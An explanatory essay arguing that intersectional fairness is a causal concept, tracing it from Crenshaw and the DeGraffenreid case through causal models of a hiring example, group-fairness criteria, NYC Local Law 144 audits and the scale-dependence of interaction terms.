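# Intersectional fairness as a causal concept: why it is more than a merged category or an interaction term

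## Intersectional discrimination and the causal terms needed to describe it

Intersectional fairness concerns whether a decision procedure, such as a hiring test or a ranking algorithm, is fair to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Black women are the standard example. A company can promote men and women at equal rates, and Black and white staff at equal rates, and still promote hardly any Black women. The legal scholar Crenshaw (1989) named the subject in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, which examined how American courts handled Black women's discrimination claims. Computer scientists took it up later, when algorithms began to score and rank people.

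In that later work, a sensitive attribute is a trait, such as race or gender, with respect to which a decision should be fair. There are two common ways to handle several sensitive attributes together. A merged category is one variable with a value for every combination, so two races and two genders give four groups. An interaction term is a product of two attributes in a regression, which lets their joint effect differ from the sum of their separate effects. Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking*, argue that intersectionality is more than either of these, and that a model of how each attribute brings about the outcome can express the rest. The court case that gave rise to the subject gives a first idea of what such a model has to express.

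### The layoffs at General Motors

In January 1974, during a recession, General Motors cut the workforce of its St. Louis assembly plant from 8,561 to 6,378. Its agreement with the United Automobile Workers required it to lay off the most recently hired workers first. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), set out who those workers were. Until May 1970 the company had kept women off the assembly line except in areas where they could go home after nine hours without disrupting production, since Missouri law forbade them longer shifts. Some women worked under that policy in the cushion room, where the plant made seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. Before 1970 the plant had one Black woman on its payroll, a janitor. It hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137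 in 1973. The layoffs reached back to workers hired after May 24, 1968. The plant lost about a quarter of its workers, and every Black woman in production was among them. (Crenshaw places the exclusion before 1964; on the appeal court's figures it lasted, with the one exception, until 1970.)

Five of the women sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination. They argued that a rule based on date of hire, though it mentions neither race nor sex, carried the company's earlier exclusion forward. Emma DeGraffenreid first applied in 1968, got a job in June 1973 and lost it seven months later. She maintained that she would have applied in 1965 if not for the company's practices. With a hiring date that early, she would have kept her job.

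In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc*, the district judge, Wangelin (1976), at first refused to decide the case without a trial because questions of fact and law remained open, but in May 1976 he returned to it on his own initiative and concluded that he could. He split the complaint into a sex claim and a race claim. On the sex claim, he reasoned partly that General Motors had hired women before the Act came into force, so the seniority system could not be perpetuating an exclusion of women. Those women were white, and their years of service hid the fact that Black women had none, so comparing women with men gave the wrong answer. He thought the race claim viable but wanted it joined to another suit against the company, *Mosley v. General Motors*. When the judge in *Mosley* refused to take it, Wangelin dismissed the whole action, the race claim without prejudice, so he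 never ruled on the comparison of Black with white workers. As Crenshaw notes, the plaintiffs in *Mosley* later won part of their case, but the court there never considered the seniority system.

The plaintiffs had asked for a different comparison, with Black women as the class, but Wangelin refused. He wrote that combining race and sex would create a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended and would open the way to new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The number of possible classes does grow quickly, since ten two-valued attributes yield 1,024 combinations. Crenshaw replies that courts apply this concern unevenly. A white man who alleges reverse discrimination also brings a combined claim, since the employer has disadvantaged neither white women nor Black men, and she found no case in which a court rejected such a claim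 for combining race and sex.

On appeal, the judges wrote that they did not "subscribe entirely" to Wangelin's reasoning. In light of two new Supreme Court opinions, they upheld part of his judgment on other grounds and sent the rest back to the lower court. In 1980 another federal appeals court held in *Jefferies* that Title VII does protect Black women. Crenshaw cites that decision but argues that even the sympathetic courts treated a Black woman's claim as a departure from the standard sex discrimination claim, which was a white woman's.

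### Crenshaw's diagnosis

Crenshaw calls the habit of thinking about disadvantage one category at a time the single-axis framework. Under this framework, sex discrimination comes to mean what happens to otherwise privileged women, and race discrimination what happens to otherwise privileged Black people. The law protects Black women only to the extent that their experience matches one of those two patterns.

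In *DeGraffenreid*, the court refused to treat Black women as a distinct group. Crenshaw's second case, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, suggests that simply giving them a category of their own would not have been enough. Moore alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions at a company where women held between 1.8 and 6.6 percent of supervisory posts in the years at issue. Because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, the court treated her as representing only Black women, and she could not use the figures for all women. The figures for Black women alone were too small to prove discrimination. Promoting two more Black women would have brought their number up to what chance predicted, and the court ruled that Moore had not made a prima facie case.

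Crenshaw admits that the two complaints look inconsistent, and explains them by comparing discrimination to traffic at a crossroads. A person standing in the intersection can be hit by a car from any direction, or by several at once, and it is not always possible to tell from the skid marks which driver was at fault. Similarly, Black women sometimes suffer discrimination much as white women do and sometimes much as Black men do. Often they suffer the combined effects of practices that discriminate by race and practices that discriminate by sex. Sometimes they suffer discrimination as Black women, in a form that is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". Two Black women can therefore have the same bad outcome but have been harmed in different ways, and a table of outcomes by group would not show the difference.

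Crenshaw objects to the form of the causal test that courts used, which asked whether the plaintiff would have fared better "but for" her race, or "but for" her sex. She pictures a basement in which people stand on one another's shoulders, with those who have a single disadvantage at the top and those who have many at the bottom. The people upstairs open a hatch for anyone who can show that one disadvantage alone keeps them below. Someone held down by two disadvantages fails the test for each, because removing either one leaves the other. A "but for" claim is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different, which causal models can state exactly. There is no logical reason for such a claim to vary only one attribute at a time.

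### The moving company

The standard example in this literature originally involved one attribute. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick imagine a moving company whose automated hiring system approves 20 percent of women. Men on average lift more than women, so hiring correlates with both gender and lifting ability, and correlation alone cannot show which of the two the system uses. When an analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value, the number approved stays the same. When the analyst randomizes lifting ability instead, approvals of women rise by 20 percent. The system therefore uses lifting ability, which matters in law because an employer can defend a criterion that hurts one group by showing that the job requires it, a defense called business necessity.

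Yang and colleagues add race. Each applicant has a gender G, a race R, a lifting ability X and an overall qualification score Y, and the company ranks applicants by Y. Here G is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and R is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one. (Yang and colleagues code the privileged status as 1, so the weights in their simulated data change sign under this coding.) In the causal graph, G and R each point to both X and Y, and X points to Y.

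A graph of this kind, together with an equation for each variable that something else in the graph affects, is a structural causal model. Each structural equation gives a variable from its direct causes plus an error, which stands for everything about the person that the model leaves out. With invented numbers, the two equations might be

X = 60 − 10G − 5R + ε_X

Y = 10 + 0.8X − 4G − 6R + ε_Y

The equations work in only one direction, so a change in G changes X but not the reverse. One possible explanation for the −5R term is that employers have kept Black applicants out of earlier jobs that build strength. Yang and colleagues set this effect to zero in the 2021 paper's simulated data.

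Gender affects the score in two ways. The arrow from G to Y is the direct path, and represents evaluators giving women lower scores regardless of how much they can lift. The path from G through X to Y is a mediated path, and X is a mediator, which is a variable that a sensitive attribute affects and that in turn affects the outcome. Race affects the score in the same two ways.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting lifting ability to X = 50 for everyone, for instance, removes the arrows into it from gender and race, as if an experimenter had assigned people their strength. A counterfactual is what would have happened to a particular person under an intervention, given what is known about her. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute it in three steps: abduction, action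 and prediction.

One Black woman has a lifting ability of 50 and a score of 42. The abduction step calculates her errors. The equations predict a lifting ability of 45, so her first error is 5. Given her actual lifting ability, they predict a score of 40, so her second error is 2. The action step sets G to 0. The prediction step then runs the equations again with the same errors, which gives a lifting ability of 60 and a score of 54. The same steps give the other rows below.

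| Change made in the model | G | R | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 50 | 42 |
| Gender changed, lifting ability held at 50 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 46 |
| Gender changed, lifting ability recomputed | 0 | 1 | 60 | 54 |
| Race changed, lifting ability recomputed | 1 | 0 | 55 | 52 |
| Both changed, lifting ability recomputed | 0 | 0 | 65 | 64 |

She loses 12 points because of her gender, 4 through the direct path and 8 through lifting ability. She loses 10 because of her race, and 22 because of both together. The two effects add because these equations contain no product of G and R. Crenshaw's fourth kind of harm, which is not a sum, would need such a product or something like it.

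### Fairness for a single attribute

Kusner and colleagues use counterfactuals to define fairness. A decision or prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair with respect to gender if, for any person, it would have had the same distribution had that person's gender been different:

P(Ŷ_{G←g} = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ_{G←g′} = y | X = x, G = g)

The subscript gives the value to which the model sets gender, and the part after the bar describes the actual person. This test is stricter than leaving gender out of the formula, because the moving company could delete G from its calculations and still penalize women through X. If the company ranks people on Y without adjustment, it fails the test, since the woman above would have scored 54 as a man. One sure way to pass is to use only quantities that gender does not affect, such as her lifting error of 5, the amount by which she exceeds what the model predicts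 for someone of her gender and race.

Many people would find that too strict for a moving company, which does need workers who can lift. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) addresses this objection by introducing resolving variables, which the sensitive attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". Unresolved discrimination remains if any path leads from the attribute to the decision without passing through such a variable. The paper's example is graduate admission at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments, although their rate within departments was slightly higher. Someone who accepts choice of department as resolving will look only at the direct path from gender to admission. Similarly, if lifting ability is resolving for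 gender, the relevant comparison for the woman above is 46 instead of 54. Both comparisons use the same causal graph but differ in a moral or legal judgment about one of its variables.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that statistics alone cannot in general reveal unresolved discrimination. Two causal graphs can generate the same joint distribution of attribute, features, outcome and prediction, even though only one contains unresolved discrimination. Any criterion that depends only on that distribution therefore gives the same result for both. This holds for a single attribute, and dividing the population into finer groups does not avoid the problem.

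### The thesis and what would decide it

With two sensitive attributes, whether a mediator is resolving must be judged separately for each, and the two judgments can differ. Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020) already allowed for this in *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, a preprint of the same work. In the 2021 paper, they use this possibility to argue more generally that intersectionality in their framework is not simply a matter of redefining several attributes as "a single product category" or of including interaction terms, because a problem may impose different constraints on different attributes. Their example is lifting ability.

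Yang and colleagues include a product of G and R in their own equation for the score, so their claim cannot be that interaction terms are a mistake. They also grant that, with categorical attributes, their equations can be rewritten using a single attribute that has one value per group, and that in the simplest cases their approach may then appear to reduce to earlier ones. They therefore need a case in which this rewriting loses something.

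Suppose the company may act on differences in lifting ability that come from gender but not on those that come from race. The woman in the example should then get back the 5 points of lifting ability she lost because of her race, but not the 10 she lost because of her gender. A merged category has a single arrow into lifting ability, so changing her from "Black woman" to "white man" restores all 15. This seems to be the required case, but a defender of merging can answer that the analyst could use "white woman" to compute her lifting ability and "white man" to compute the rest of her score, which gives the same number. If every defensible rule can be copied in this way, and the merged variable can also supply the reason for picking those two values, the thesis is false and the causal account is only a change of notation. The thesis is true if the choice makes sense only to someone who already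 treats race and gender as separate causes whose effects need separate justification.

The example still depends on three assumptions. The first is that accepting a mediator for gender while rejecting it for race can be defended. The second is that changing a person's race in the model while leaving her gender alone is meaningful, and Kilbertus and colleagues call interventions on such deeply rooted properties "notoriously difficult to conceptualize". The third is that the effects of race and gender on lifting ability add, which allows the 15 points to be split into 10 and 5. If being a Black woman affected lifting ability in some further way, some points would belong to neither attribute alone, and the company's rule would not determine whether to give them back.

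## Merging sensitive attributes into one category

For the moving company, a merged category turns gender G and race R into a single variable A with four values: white man, Black man, white woman and Black woman. An analyst can then work out an acceptance rate or an average score for each value separately, so the figure for Black women does not have to follow from the figures for all women and all Black applicants. The plaintiffs in *DeGraffenreid* asked for this kind of comparison. Merging loses no information about group membership, since A determines both G and R. (A regression on G, R and their product can fit the same four averages, so merging is closer to adding an interaction term than it may look.)

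### Fairness gerrymandering

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses a small example to show what an analyst can miss by checking race and gender one at a time. Half the population is Black and half is white, half are men and half are women, and race and gender are independent. A classifier accepts Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. With 400 applicants, the acceptances are as follows:

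| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| All | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Men, women, Black applicants and white applicants each have an acceptance rate of 50 percent, so the classifier satisfies statistical parity, which requires equal acceptance rates, for gender and race separately. But each of the four combinations of race and gender has an acceptance rate of either 0 or 100 percent, the largest possible violation of parity. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. If qualified applicants are spread evenly over the four groups, false positive rates are also equal by race and by gender, so comparing error rates for each attribute alone does not reveal the disparity either.

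This result can occur without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real datasets. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites 2019 experiments in which methods designed to make algorithms fair often met their constraints for each attribute separately but substantially violated them for combined groups.

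### How large a gap, and for how many people

Once there are many groups, an analyst needs a rule for which gaps matter. Kearns and colleagues multiply each gap by the size of the group. For a group g, let α(g) be its share of the population and β(g) the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. A classifier satisfies their criterion if, for every group in a chosen collection,

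α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ

where γ is the largest violation the analyst will tolerate. In the example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 0.5 below the overall rate, so their weighted gap is 0.125. For women as a whole it is 0.

The weighting makes it possible to estimate the violation well for all the groups at once, including those with few members, from a large enough sample. But it also means that unfairness to a small group can have almost no effect on the criterion, as Kearns and colleagues acknowledge. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) object to this in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*. In their example, a majority has an acceptance rate of 80 percent and a minority a rate of 10 percent. If the minority makes up a share p of the population, its weighted gap is 0.7p(1 − p). That is 0.175 when the minority is half the population but only about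 0.014 when it is 2 percent. With a limit of γ = 0.02, the first case would be a violation and the second would not, although the minority's chances are equally bad in both.

Foulds and colleagues instead limit the ratio between groups, whatever their size. Their criterion, differential fairness, requires that

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | A = a) / P(Ŷ = y | A = a′) ≤ e^ε

for every outcome y and every pair of combined groups a and a′. If all groups have the same rates, ε is 0. The starting point was the 80 percent rule, a guideline in US federal regulations that takes a selection rate below four fifths of a more favored group's as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of about 0.223. Because the bound covers rejections as well as acceptances, it can be stricter than the federal guideline.

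If the ratio bound holds for the combined groups, it also holds for the larger ones. The acceptance rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women and white women, so it lies between them. The same is true of men, so the ratio between women and men cannot be more extreme than the most extreme ratio among the four combined groups.

Foulds and colleagues check this on university admissions figures adapted from medical data. Among applicants of race 1, the university admits 93.1 percent of gender A and 86.7 percent of gender B. Among applicants of race 2, it admits 73.0 and 68.8 percent. Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall (78.0 versus 82.6 percent), because most applicants of gender A belong to race 2. Even with this reversal, ε is 0.23 for gender alone and 0.87 for race alone, both below the 1.51 for the combined groups. (The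 largest ratio comes from rejections, which are about 4.5 times as common for gender B of race 2 as for gender A of race 1.) However, a low ε for each attribute does not guarantee a low ε for the combined groups. In the gerrymandering example, ε is 0 for gender and for race but infinite for the two together.

A classifier can be trained toward this goal with some loss of accuracy. On a standard census dataset, an ordinary classifier was 83.9 percent accurate, and its predicted probabilities differed between groups by a factor of up to 5.2. Foulds and colleagues trained another classifier with the 80 percent rule as its target. It was 82.3 percent accurate, and the factor fell to about 1.5. The improvement was smaller for actual yes-or-no decisions, where the factor fell from about 8.3 to 5.3.

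### Accuracy for overlapping groups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, ask for accurate predictions instead of equal rates. A predictor x assigns each person i a probability x_i of some outcome, such as repaying a loan, and p*_i is the person's true probability. The predictor is calibrated for a group S if, among the members of S who receive a prediction v, the average true probability is close to v:

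|E[p*_i | i ∈ S, x_i = v] − v| ≤ α

Here α is the permitted error and is unrelated to the group sizes above. The full definition also exempts a small part of S. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated for every group in a chosen collection.

Predictions can be calibrated for a large group and still discriminate within it. Suppose half the members of a community are certain to repay a loan and the other half are certain not to. A bank that predicts a 50 percent chance of repayment for everyone is perfectly calibrated for the community, but it treats the good borrowers the same as the bad ones. If the predictions must also be calibrated for the group of good borrowers, the prediction for them must be close to 100 percent.

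Multiaccuracy is weaker, requiring only that the average prediction for each group be right. A simple algorithm achieves it by predicting 50 percent for everyone, then repeatedly finding a group whose average is off and shifting all of that group's predictions by the error, until it finds no such group. Multiaccuracy still permits some odd predictors, such as one that gives half of a group 0 percent and the other half 100 percent when every member's true probability is 50 percent. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) presents a method that corrects an existing predictor using only its outputs and a fairly small set of labeled data. The method can improve accuracy for groups such as Black women even when it does not receive race or gender as an input.

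The description of earlier work as using one product category fits Foulds and colleagues well, but Kearns and Hébert-Johnson imperfectly. Kearns and colleagues audit a collection of groups that can overlap. It can include women, Black people and Black women, as well as the combined group of Black men and white women, which no single value of A picks out. In the gerrymandering example, this combined group's weighted gap is 0.25, twice that of Black women. In one experiment, Kearns and colleagues roughly equalized false positive rates across every group that a linear threshold on 18 protected attributes could define. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues depart further from the description, since their groups need not depend on sensitive attributes at all.

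The collection of groups must still be limited because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified. Even a sensible collection can contain too many groups to check one by one. They prove that finding an unfairly treated group is essentially the same problem as predicting the classifier's decisions from the sensitive attributes. In the example, neither gender nor race alone predicts the decisions better than a coin toss, but guessing "reject" for Black women and "accept" for everyone else is right 75 percent of the time. This kind of prediction is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often succeed in practice. Kearns and colleagues therefore train a fair classifier using two competing algorithms, one that proposes classifiers and one that searches for the group with the largest violation.

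### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires employers to look at combined groups. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion, and the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the nation. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

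The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city's enforcement agency, sets out the calculation. The auditor divides the selection rate for each category by the rate for the most selected category, which gives an impact ratio. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the overall median instead of the selection rate. The auditor compares the sexes, then seven categories of race and ethnicity, and finally the 14 combinations of the two. The department's example of a resume-screening tool includes these figures.

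| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| Black applicants | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| Native American or Alaska Native applicants | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

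No ratio for sex alone or for race alone is below 0.84, so the tool would pass the 80 percent rule on either attribute. Native American women fall just below the line once the auditor combines the two. The rule itself sets no minimum ratio, and asks only that employers calculate the figures and publish them. (One row of the department's example must be a mistake. It puts the selection rate for Hispanic applicants at 50 percent, but at 43.9 percent for Hispanic men and 43.2 percent for Hispanic women, and an average cannot be higher than both its parts. The corrected ratio for Hispanic applicants is still 0.84.)

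The city's rules page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, lists the rule as adopted, effective July 5, 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department did little to look for violations on its own but has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale was telling clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

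Even with better enforcement, the audits would cover only one type of bias, disparate impact, and only race and gender. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, avoids the official term "bias audit" for this reason.

### Small cells

The only ratio below 0.8 in the department's example is based on 17 women. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. The usual approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 18 to 65 percent for their selection rate, which is compatible with both severe discrimination and favoritism. Moore had the same problem with a small sample in her case against Hughes Helicopters.

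The rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, although the summary must still include the category's size, its selection rate and the reason for the omission. The 17 women are 0.7 percent of the applicants, so the auditor could drop the only ratio below the line. The department's second example has 168 applicants, including four men and four women who are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Each group is 2.4 percent of the total, so the auditor has to report its ratio even though a single person changes the selection rate by 25 percentage points. A ratio's reliability depends mainly on how many people are in the group, which a percentage cutoff does not measure.

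More attributes make this worse. If 10,000 applicants were spread evenly over the 1,024 combinations of ten two-valued attributes, each combination would have fewer than ten applicants. An analyst who also wants to check every larger group, such as all women or all disabled women, has 59,048 groups to consider. The averaging property of the ratio bound makes it unnecessary to check the larger groups, but the analyst must still check the 1,024 small ones.

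With so many groups, some will seem to be treated unfairly just by chance. Suppose a tool accepts people by tossing a coin, and each of the 1,024 groups has ten applicants. On average, the tool will reject everyone in one group. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that small groups are "both hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance".

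Smoothing and partial pooling can reduce the problem. Foulds and colleagues smooth their counts by adding a small constant to each outcome, so that a group of four with no acceptances does not produce a rate of exactly zero and an infinite ε. Bi and colleagues discuss partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate toward a shared value, more strongly when the group has less data. For example, if an analyst added 50 hypothetical applicants, selected at the overall rate of 47.5 percent, to every group in the resume example, the ratio for Native American women compared with white men would rise from 0.789 to about 0.89. This figure is more stable, but if the tool does discriminate against these women, pooling will hide part of the discrimination.

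Pooling also requires deciding which groups resemble one another. A merged category is only a list of 14 labels, so it gives no reason to treat Native American women as more like Native American men than like Asian men. It seems natural to estimate the rate for Native American women partly from other women and partly from Native American men, but doing so treats sex and race as separate attributes again.

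### Two worlds with the same scores

Unlimited data would solve the problem of small cells, but auditing outcomes by merged group would still not reveal how the differences arose. Two simplified versions of the moving company illustrate this, with X again standing for lifting ability and Y for the qualification score.

World 1: X = 10 − 4G and Y = X − 2R

World 2: X = 10 − 2R and Y = X − 4G

In World 1, women can lift less on average, and evaluators take two points off the scores of Black applicants. In World 2, Black applicants can lift less on average, and evaluators take four points off the scores of women. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 10 − 4G − 2R in both worlds.

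| Group | X in World 1 | X in World 2 | Y in both worlds | Y without direct effects, World 1 | Y without direct effects, World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Black men | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| White women | 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Black women | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The mean scores are 10, 8, 6 and 4 in both worlds. Real scores vary within groups, but if each equation has an error term with the same distribution in both worlds, each group's entire score distribution is still the same. So no test based only on merged group and score can tell the worlds apart. Any impact ratio, weighted gap or value of ε that an auditor calculates from the scores will be identical.

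The last two columns show why the difference matters. If lifting ability is resolving for both attributes, the company should remove only the direct effects. In World 1, this raises Black applicants by two points and leaves women behind men. In World 2, it raises women by four points and leaves Black applicants behind white ones, so white women and Black men rank in the opposite order from World 1.

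The company's legal position could also differ between the two worlds. If it hires everyone with a score of at least 7, it hires all the men and none of the women in either world. After the correction in World 1, it still hires only men, and can argue that the job requires lifting. After the correction in World 2, every group would score at least 7, so the women were rejected only because of the evaluators. A Local Law 144 audit would give the same impact ratios in both worlds.

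None of this matters if lifting ability is non-resolving for both attributes. The company then has to remove every effect of race and gender, which raises the mean score of all four groups to 10 in both worlds. It can do this by adding the difference between white men's mean and a group's mean to each score in that group, which requires only the merged category and the scores.

People who work on these criteria know about the limit. Foulds and colleagues write that their measure does not determine whether an inequity comes from discrimination or systemic factors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that Kilbertus and colleagues' criticism of purely statistical criteria also applies to calibration and multicalibration.

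A statistical test that also takes lifting ability into account would distinguish these two worlds. In World 1, white and Black men have the same lifting ability but scores of 10 and 8. In World 2, white men and white women have the same lifting ability but scores of 10 and 6. Foulds and colleagues offer a version of their criterion that applies the ratio bound separately at each value of a variable, such as the department to which a student applied. The analyst still has to decide which variables to hold fixed, and choosing lifting ability means accepting it as a legitimate ground for differences. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that such a test is not always enough.

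The merged category A can also be a node in a causal graph, with arrows from A to lifting ability and to the score. That graph gives the same corrected scores as the table. The two worlds therefore show that the model needs the mediator, but not that it needs separate arrows for gender and race. It needs separate arrows only if a rule accepts lifting ability for one attribute and rejects it for the other.

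## Interaction terms and causal interaction

An interaction term lets a regression describe the same group differences as a merged category. For the moving company, where G is 1 for a woman and R is 1 for a Black applicant, the regression is

E[Y | R, G] = a + bR + cG + dRG

The average score is then a for white men, a + b for Black men, a + c for white women and a + b + c + d for Black women. Four coefficients describe four averages, so anyone who knows the averages can calculate the coefficients, and the reverse. The coefficient on the product is

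d = (Black women) − (Black men) − (white women) + (white men)

where each label stands for that group's average. If d is zero, the gap between Black women and white men is the gap for Black men plus the gap for white women. Statisticians call a regression saturated when it has a separate coefficient for every group it could distinguish, as this one does.

The gerrymandering classifier, which accepts only Black men and white women, is an extreme case. Its acceptance rates give a = 0, b = 100, c = 100 and d = −200. Without the product term, the best-fitting regression predicts 50 percent for everyone.

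With two binary attributes, a saturated regression therefore contains the same information as the merged category and has the same limits. In both versions of the moving company whose groups averaged 10, 8, 6 and 4, the coefficients are a = 10, b = −2, c = −4 and d = 0, although evaluators penalized Black applicants in one version and women in the other. The regression is more convenient in practice because, as VanderWeele and Knol (2014) explain in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, standard software reports an estimate of d with a confidence interval, so an analyst can see how far the group averages are from additive.

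### Where the two treatments differ

A regression can use age as a number, but a merged category has to divide it into bands. Suppose evaluators take points off women's scores, 2 points at age 20, 8 at 40 and 14 at 60. A regression with age, gender and their product needs only four coefficients to describe this. A merged variable with a value for each gender at each year of age from 20 to 64 has 90 groups, many of them nearly empty. But this regression can only describe a penalty that changes linearly with age. If employers mostly penalize women of about 30 because they expect them to have children, the regression will miss that peak, which age bands might show.

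The treatments also differ when an analyst leaves out products of three or more attributes, as analysts often do. With ten two-valued attributes, a saturated regression has 1,024 coefficients, as many as there are merged groups. A regression with only the separate effects and pairwise products has 56. The smaller model assumes, for instance, that race and gender combine in the same way for disabled and non-disabled people.

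That assumption can hide a second layer of gerrymandering. Suppose half of all applicants are disabled, independently of race and gender, and a classifier accepts only people who belong to none or exactly two of three groups: women, Black people and disabled people. It rejects disabled Black women, who belong to all three, and accepts other Black women, so it accepts 50 percent of Black women overall. The acceptance rate is also 50 percent for every other combination of two attributes. A regression with every product of two attributes therefore predicts 50 percent for all eight groups, although each group's true rate is either 0 or 100 percent.

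Still, leaving out interaction terms can make estimates more accurate when data are scarce. Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer (2022), in *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*, simulated populations with 192 groups and compared several ways of estimating how common a health outcome is in each. With 2,000 or 5,000 people in total, a regression with no interaction terms was more accurate than either a saturated regression or a separate calculation for each group, even though the simulated data contained interactions. With 50,000 people, about 260 per group, it was less accurate than both.

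The reason is a trade-off between bias and variance. In one check with 2,000 people and an outcome that affected about 15 percent of them, the regression without interactions had a bias of up to 12 percentage points for some groups. Calculating each group's rate separately kept the bias to about 2.5 points or less, but the estimate for a typical group varied by about 13 points from one sample to the next, compared with about 2 for the regression.

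The same simulations show how much the two treatments differ when some attributes are numeric. When all six variables were categorical, the saturated regression needed 192 coefficients, and with 2,000 people and the more common outcome it produced an answer in 16.7 percent of runs. When two of the variables were numeric, it needed 64 coefficients for the same 192 groups and produced an answer in 99.8 percent of runs.

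Mahendran and colleagues recommend a compromise called MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy). It predicts each group's rate from the separate effects of its attributes, then adds a correction for that group, which it shrinks toward zero if the group is small. In small samples it did about as well as the regression without interactions, and in larger ones it did better. In a US health survey, the estimated rate of high blood pressure among Black men aged 60 or over with incomes above the poverty line was 76.5 percent without interactions and 65.3 percent with MAIHDA. MAIHDA is a form of partial pooling, in which a small group's estimate moves toward the rate predicted from its separate attributes. That prediction is possible only because the analyst has listed race, gender, age and income separately.

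### Interaction depends on the scale

Whether two penalties are additive depends on what the analyst measures. Suppose applicants' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every group, and average 0 for white men, −0.5 for Black men, −0.5 for white women and −1 for Black women. The scores have no interaction, since the two half-point penalties add up to the one-point penalty for Black women. The company selects everyone above a cutoff. In the table, additive interaction is the value of d calculated from the selection rates, in percentage points. Multiplicative interaction is the selection rate for Black women divided by what it would be if each disadvantage reduced it by the same proportion as it does alone.

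| Cutoff | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Additive interaction | Multiplicative interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 2.3% | +4.8 | 0.81 |
| −0.5 | 69.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0 | 0.85 |
| −1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 50.0% | −4.2 | 0.88 |

With a cutoff of 1, being Black lowers a man's chance of selection by 9.2 percentage points, and being a woman lowers a white applicant's chance by the same amount. If these losses added, Black women would have an impossible selection rate of −2.5 percent. Their actual rate is 2.3 percent, which is 4.8 points higher. In proportional terms, each disadvantage alone multiplies the selection rate by 0.42, so both together should leave Black women with a rate of 2.8 percent, which is more than their actual rate. Black women therefore seem to suffer less than the two penalties combined on the additive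 scale and more on the proportional scale, although the evaluators applied only those same two penalties to them. Moving the cutoff is enough to make the additive interaction disappear or change sign.

VanderWeele and Knol find the same conflict in data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11 percent for people with neither exposure, 0.95 percent for those who only smoked, 0.67 percent for those exposed only to asbestos and 4.5 percent for those with both exposures. The additive interaction is about +3 percentage points, while the multiplicative measure is 0.78, which is below 1, the value for no interaction. They add that if both factors affect the outcome, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales. Reporting "an interaction" without naming the scale therefore tells readers little more than that both factors matter.

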